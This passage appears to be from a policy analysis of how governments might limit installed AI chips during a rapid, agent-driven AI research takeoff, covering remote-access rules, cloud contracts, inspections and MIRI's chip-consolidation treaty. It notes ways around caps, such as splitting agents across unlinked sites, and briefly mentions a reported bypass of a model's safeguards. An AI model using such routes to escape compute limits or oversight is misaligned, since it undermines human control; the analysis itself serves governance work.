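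Proposals go further than the law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests pre-approvals and reports on data centre use. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that governments agree on legally binding computation limits and that the hardware itself report its use to an international agency. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A government could learn from an audit that a takeoff had begun, but the audit wouldn't limit the use of any chips.

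The US government has already, within hours, changed what installed chips do, though for a different purpose. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complying required disabling both models for every customer. The government apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It lifted the order on 30 June.

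An order like this is quick, but it wouldn't slow a takeoff much. It took two models away from customers and left Anthropic free to use the chips for other work. In a takeoff, the developer could use those chips to run its research agents. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could have disrupted research by removing part of the staff. Agents that need few people would be much less affected.

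The legal basis was also weak. Commerce told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export license, and cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model over the internet doesn't fit the existing definition of an export, because the user sees the model's answers, not the model. It considers the alternative, sanctions law, an even weaker basis. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order. Even if the government's reading is right, export law applies only when a foreign country or foreign person is involved, so it wouldn't cover an American developer whose American staff run agents on chips in Texas.

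### Conditions on cloud contracts

A cloud company can reduce a tenant's computing power remotely, but its contract determines whether it may. A contract could let the company suspend service if the tenant exceeded a limit on automated research, though the tenant would have to accept that clause before the takeoff. Without one, the company would probably have to wait for a notice period, such as the 90 days in the agreements between Anthropic and SpaceX, or risk a very large lawsuit.

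Cloud companies also have little reason to act alone, since they would lose rent and the tenant could move to a competitor. A government could make the clause compulsory. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have set a different kind of condition by requiring American cloud giants to keep at least half of their installed computing power in the United States, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains. BIS formally rescinded that rule in November 2026.

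Chip sellers can set conditions too. Nvidia has said it will no longer sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. It also plans to make some foreign cloud companies verify where its chips are, Lau and colleagues report. Control over new supply gives a seller power over chips it has already sold, because buyers who want the next delivery have a reason to comply. That power would be weaker in a takeoff of a few months, when a buyer might care more about using its present chips than about next year's order.

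### Rules on remote access

The American remote-access rule of November 2026 is the clearest case of a government regulating chips after installation. BIS requires a license when a foreign data centre provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. TPP is a measure of a chip's peak speed:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

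An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That many chips could run about 4,000 frontier-size AI agents in the middle case of the earlier estimate. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low.

The rule applies to installed chips because BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer of the hardware. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that bought its chips legally for other customers would need a license before renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. This duty applies to whoever has the chips, even an operator that took no part in importing them. Operators also have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. If an operator can't or won't provide that information, its chip supplier has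 to treat this as a warning sign.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives 19 November as the effective date, so the 90-day transition for existing rentals ends on 17 February 2027. This measure acts faster than a halt in chip sales but too slowly for the shortest takeoffs.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work. A group of research agents can be split between unconnected sites more easily than a large training run can. A company might rent 700 H100s at each of a hundred unconnected sites and have 70,000 in total without crossing the threshold at any of them. BIS could argue that agents working on one project make the sites "linked", but it would first have to discover the arrangement.

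BIS may also lack the authority for parts of the rule. Its earlier guidance had exempted rented computing power, and it had asked Congress for a new law. The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), but the Senate hadn't passed it when BIS issued the rule. BIS now says its rules have prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023, a claim that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks. In late November, lawmakers were also considering a permanent ban on Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips as part of the annual defence bill.

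Like the older export controls, the rule wouldn't slow a takeoff at an American company.

### Reporting and inspecting large sites

A cap is of little use if nobody can check compliance. The cheapest check is for inspectors to visit a data centre, count the chips and compare the number with the operator's records. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such inspections are possible immediately if inspectors can get in. The paper's high-tech alternative is an on-chip mechanism that proves the chip's location remotely.

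Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. To find out, inspectors would need records of the jobs that ran on them, or hardware that could distinguish training from inference. Even this distinction wouldn't be enough to enforce a cap on automated research, because research agents and customer service both use inference.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, lasted longer than most of the takeoffs in dispute. The Commerce Department began it in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Its agents made on-site checks with the Singapore police, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. BIS didn't put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Part of the delay came from handing the case over to the Justice Department, so the case isn't a fair measure of how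 long an inspection takes.

Inspection would be easiest at the largest sites, which are too big to hide and belong to companies that already keep detailed records. An American inspectorate could cover much of the frontier developers' computing power by starting there. Inspections of one country's sites by another would raise fears of espionage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether each side can tell that the others are complying.

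### Gathering chips into monitored sites

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of AI research. Countries would also move their existing chips to facilities that inspectors could monitor.

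According to notes to an earlier treaty draft, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, countries would gather all connected groups of AI chips above a small size, and the vast majority of AI chips overall. Large data centres could presumably be monitored where they stand, while owners of smaller groups would have to move their chips. The other parties to the treaty would verify the process.

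According to the notes, this verification should be straightforward for large data centres, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Small data centres are harder to verify, so an international agency would oversee each country's own efforts, which would build some confidence but leave more room for cheating. That is a serious gap in a software-driven takeoff, because a few hundred chips can run thousands of agents, though they would support few large experiments.

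Much of the groundwork also hasn't been done. Before the agreement takes effect, the draft would have governments find out where the world's AI chips are, identify data centres that aren't public, trace smuggling routes and begin tracking chips. It also calls for research during that period into hardware that could verify a chip's location and the kind of work it does.

Some countries might refuse to join and keep working towards superintelligence while the others stopped. MIRI replies that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could still detect and deter such a project. This is plausible while a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips. It would be less plausible if China could make enough of its own, or if a country outside the coalition already had a large stock.

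The research restrictions would help a limit on chips last, because they would slow software progress. But an idea for a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. Governments also couldn't negotiate such a treaty during a takeoff of a few months, so it would have to be in force already.

### What has to be ready beforehand

The installed-base view is right that only measures on running chips can change the total within a few weeks. But governments need to prepare those measures before a takeoff begins, because they require a legal power that courts would uphold, people who can enter data centres and understand what they find, and a list of who has which chips. OpenAI could stop its own work in a day because it already had the access, the staff and the records. The American government in late 2026 has some of this for exports to China and very little for research at home.

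National measures also have limited reach abroad. If the United States froze automated research at its own companies and China didn't join, a freeze much longer than seven months could use up the American lead, since the best Chinese models lag by seven months on average. The freeze might also slow Chinese developers, who learn partly from American models, but a government could hardly count on that. An American developer might also try to move its research abroad. In November, BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's export control on the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight. A cap would therefore have to apply to the company's research wherever it takes place, not just in its American data centres.

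Controls on new supply can help with this problem by keeping a rival's stock of chips small, so that a country can restrict its own developers for longer before the rival catches up. The controls also give a coalition something to withhold from countries that refuse inspections. *Keep the Future Human* relies on this and would restrict chip exports to countries outside its proposed agreement.

The other contribution is the record of who has the chips. A seller can record a chip's serial number, buyer and destination with little effort, but once the chip has passed through several middlemen, finding it can take investigators years. The backlog grows quickly. On Epoch AI's median estimates, an inspectorate starting at the end of 2024 would have had to look for about 180,000 smuggled H100e in China, and one starting a year later for 660,000.

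Good records are unusually valuable when new supply is growing fast. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so a register of only the chips installed that year would have covered about two-thirds of the stock by December. If governments start a register later, they will have to trace more of the stock after it has been installed.

The November rule creates a small part of such a register. Suppliers that use its exemption for American-owned buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil must report each month what they sold, how much, to whom and where it went, according to The National Law Review. The rule requires no such reports for chips installed in the United States, which has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power.
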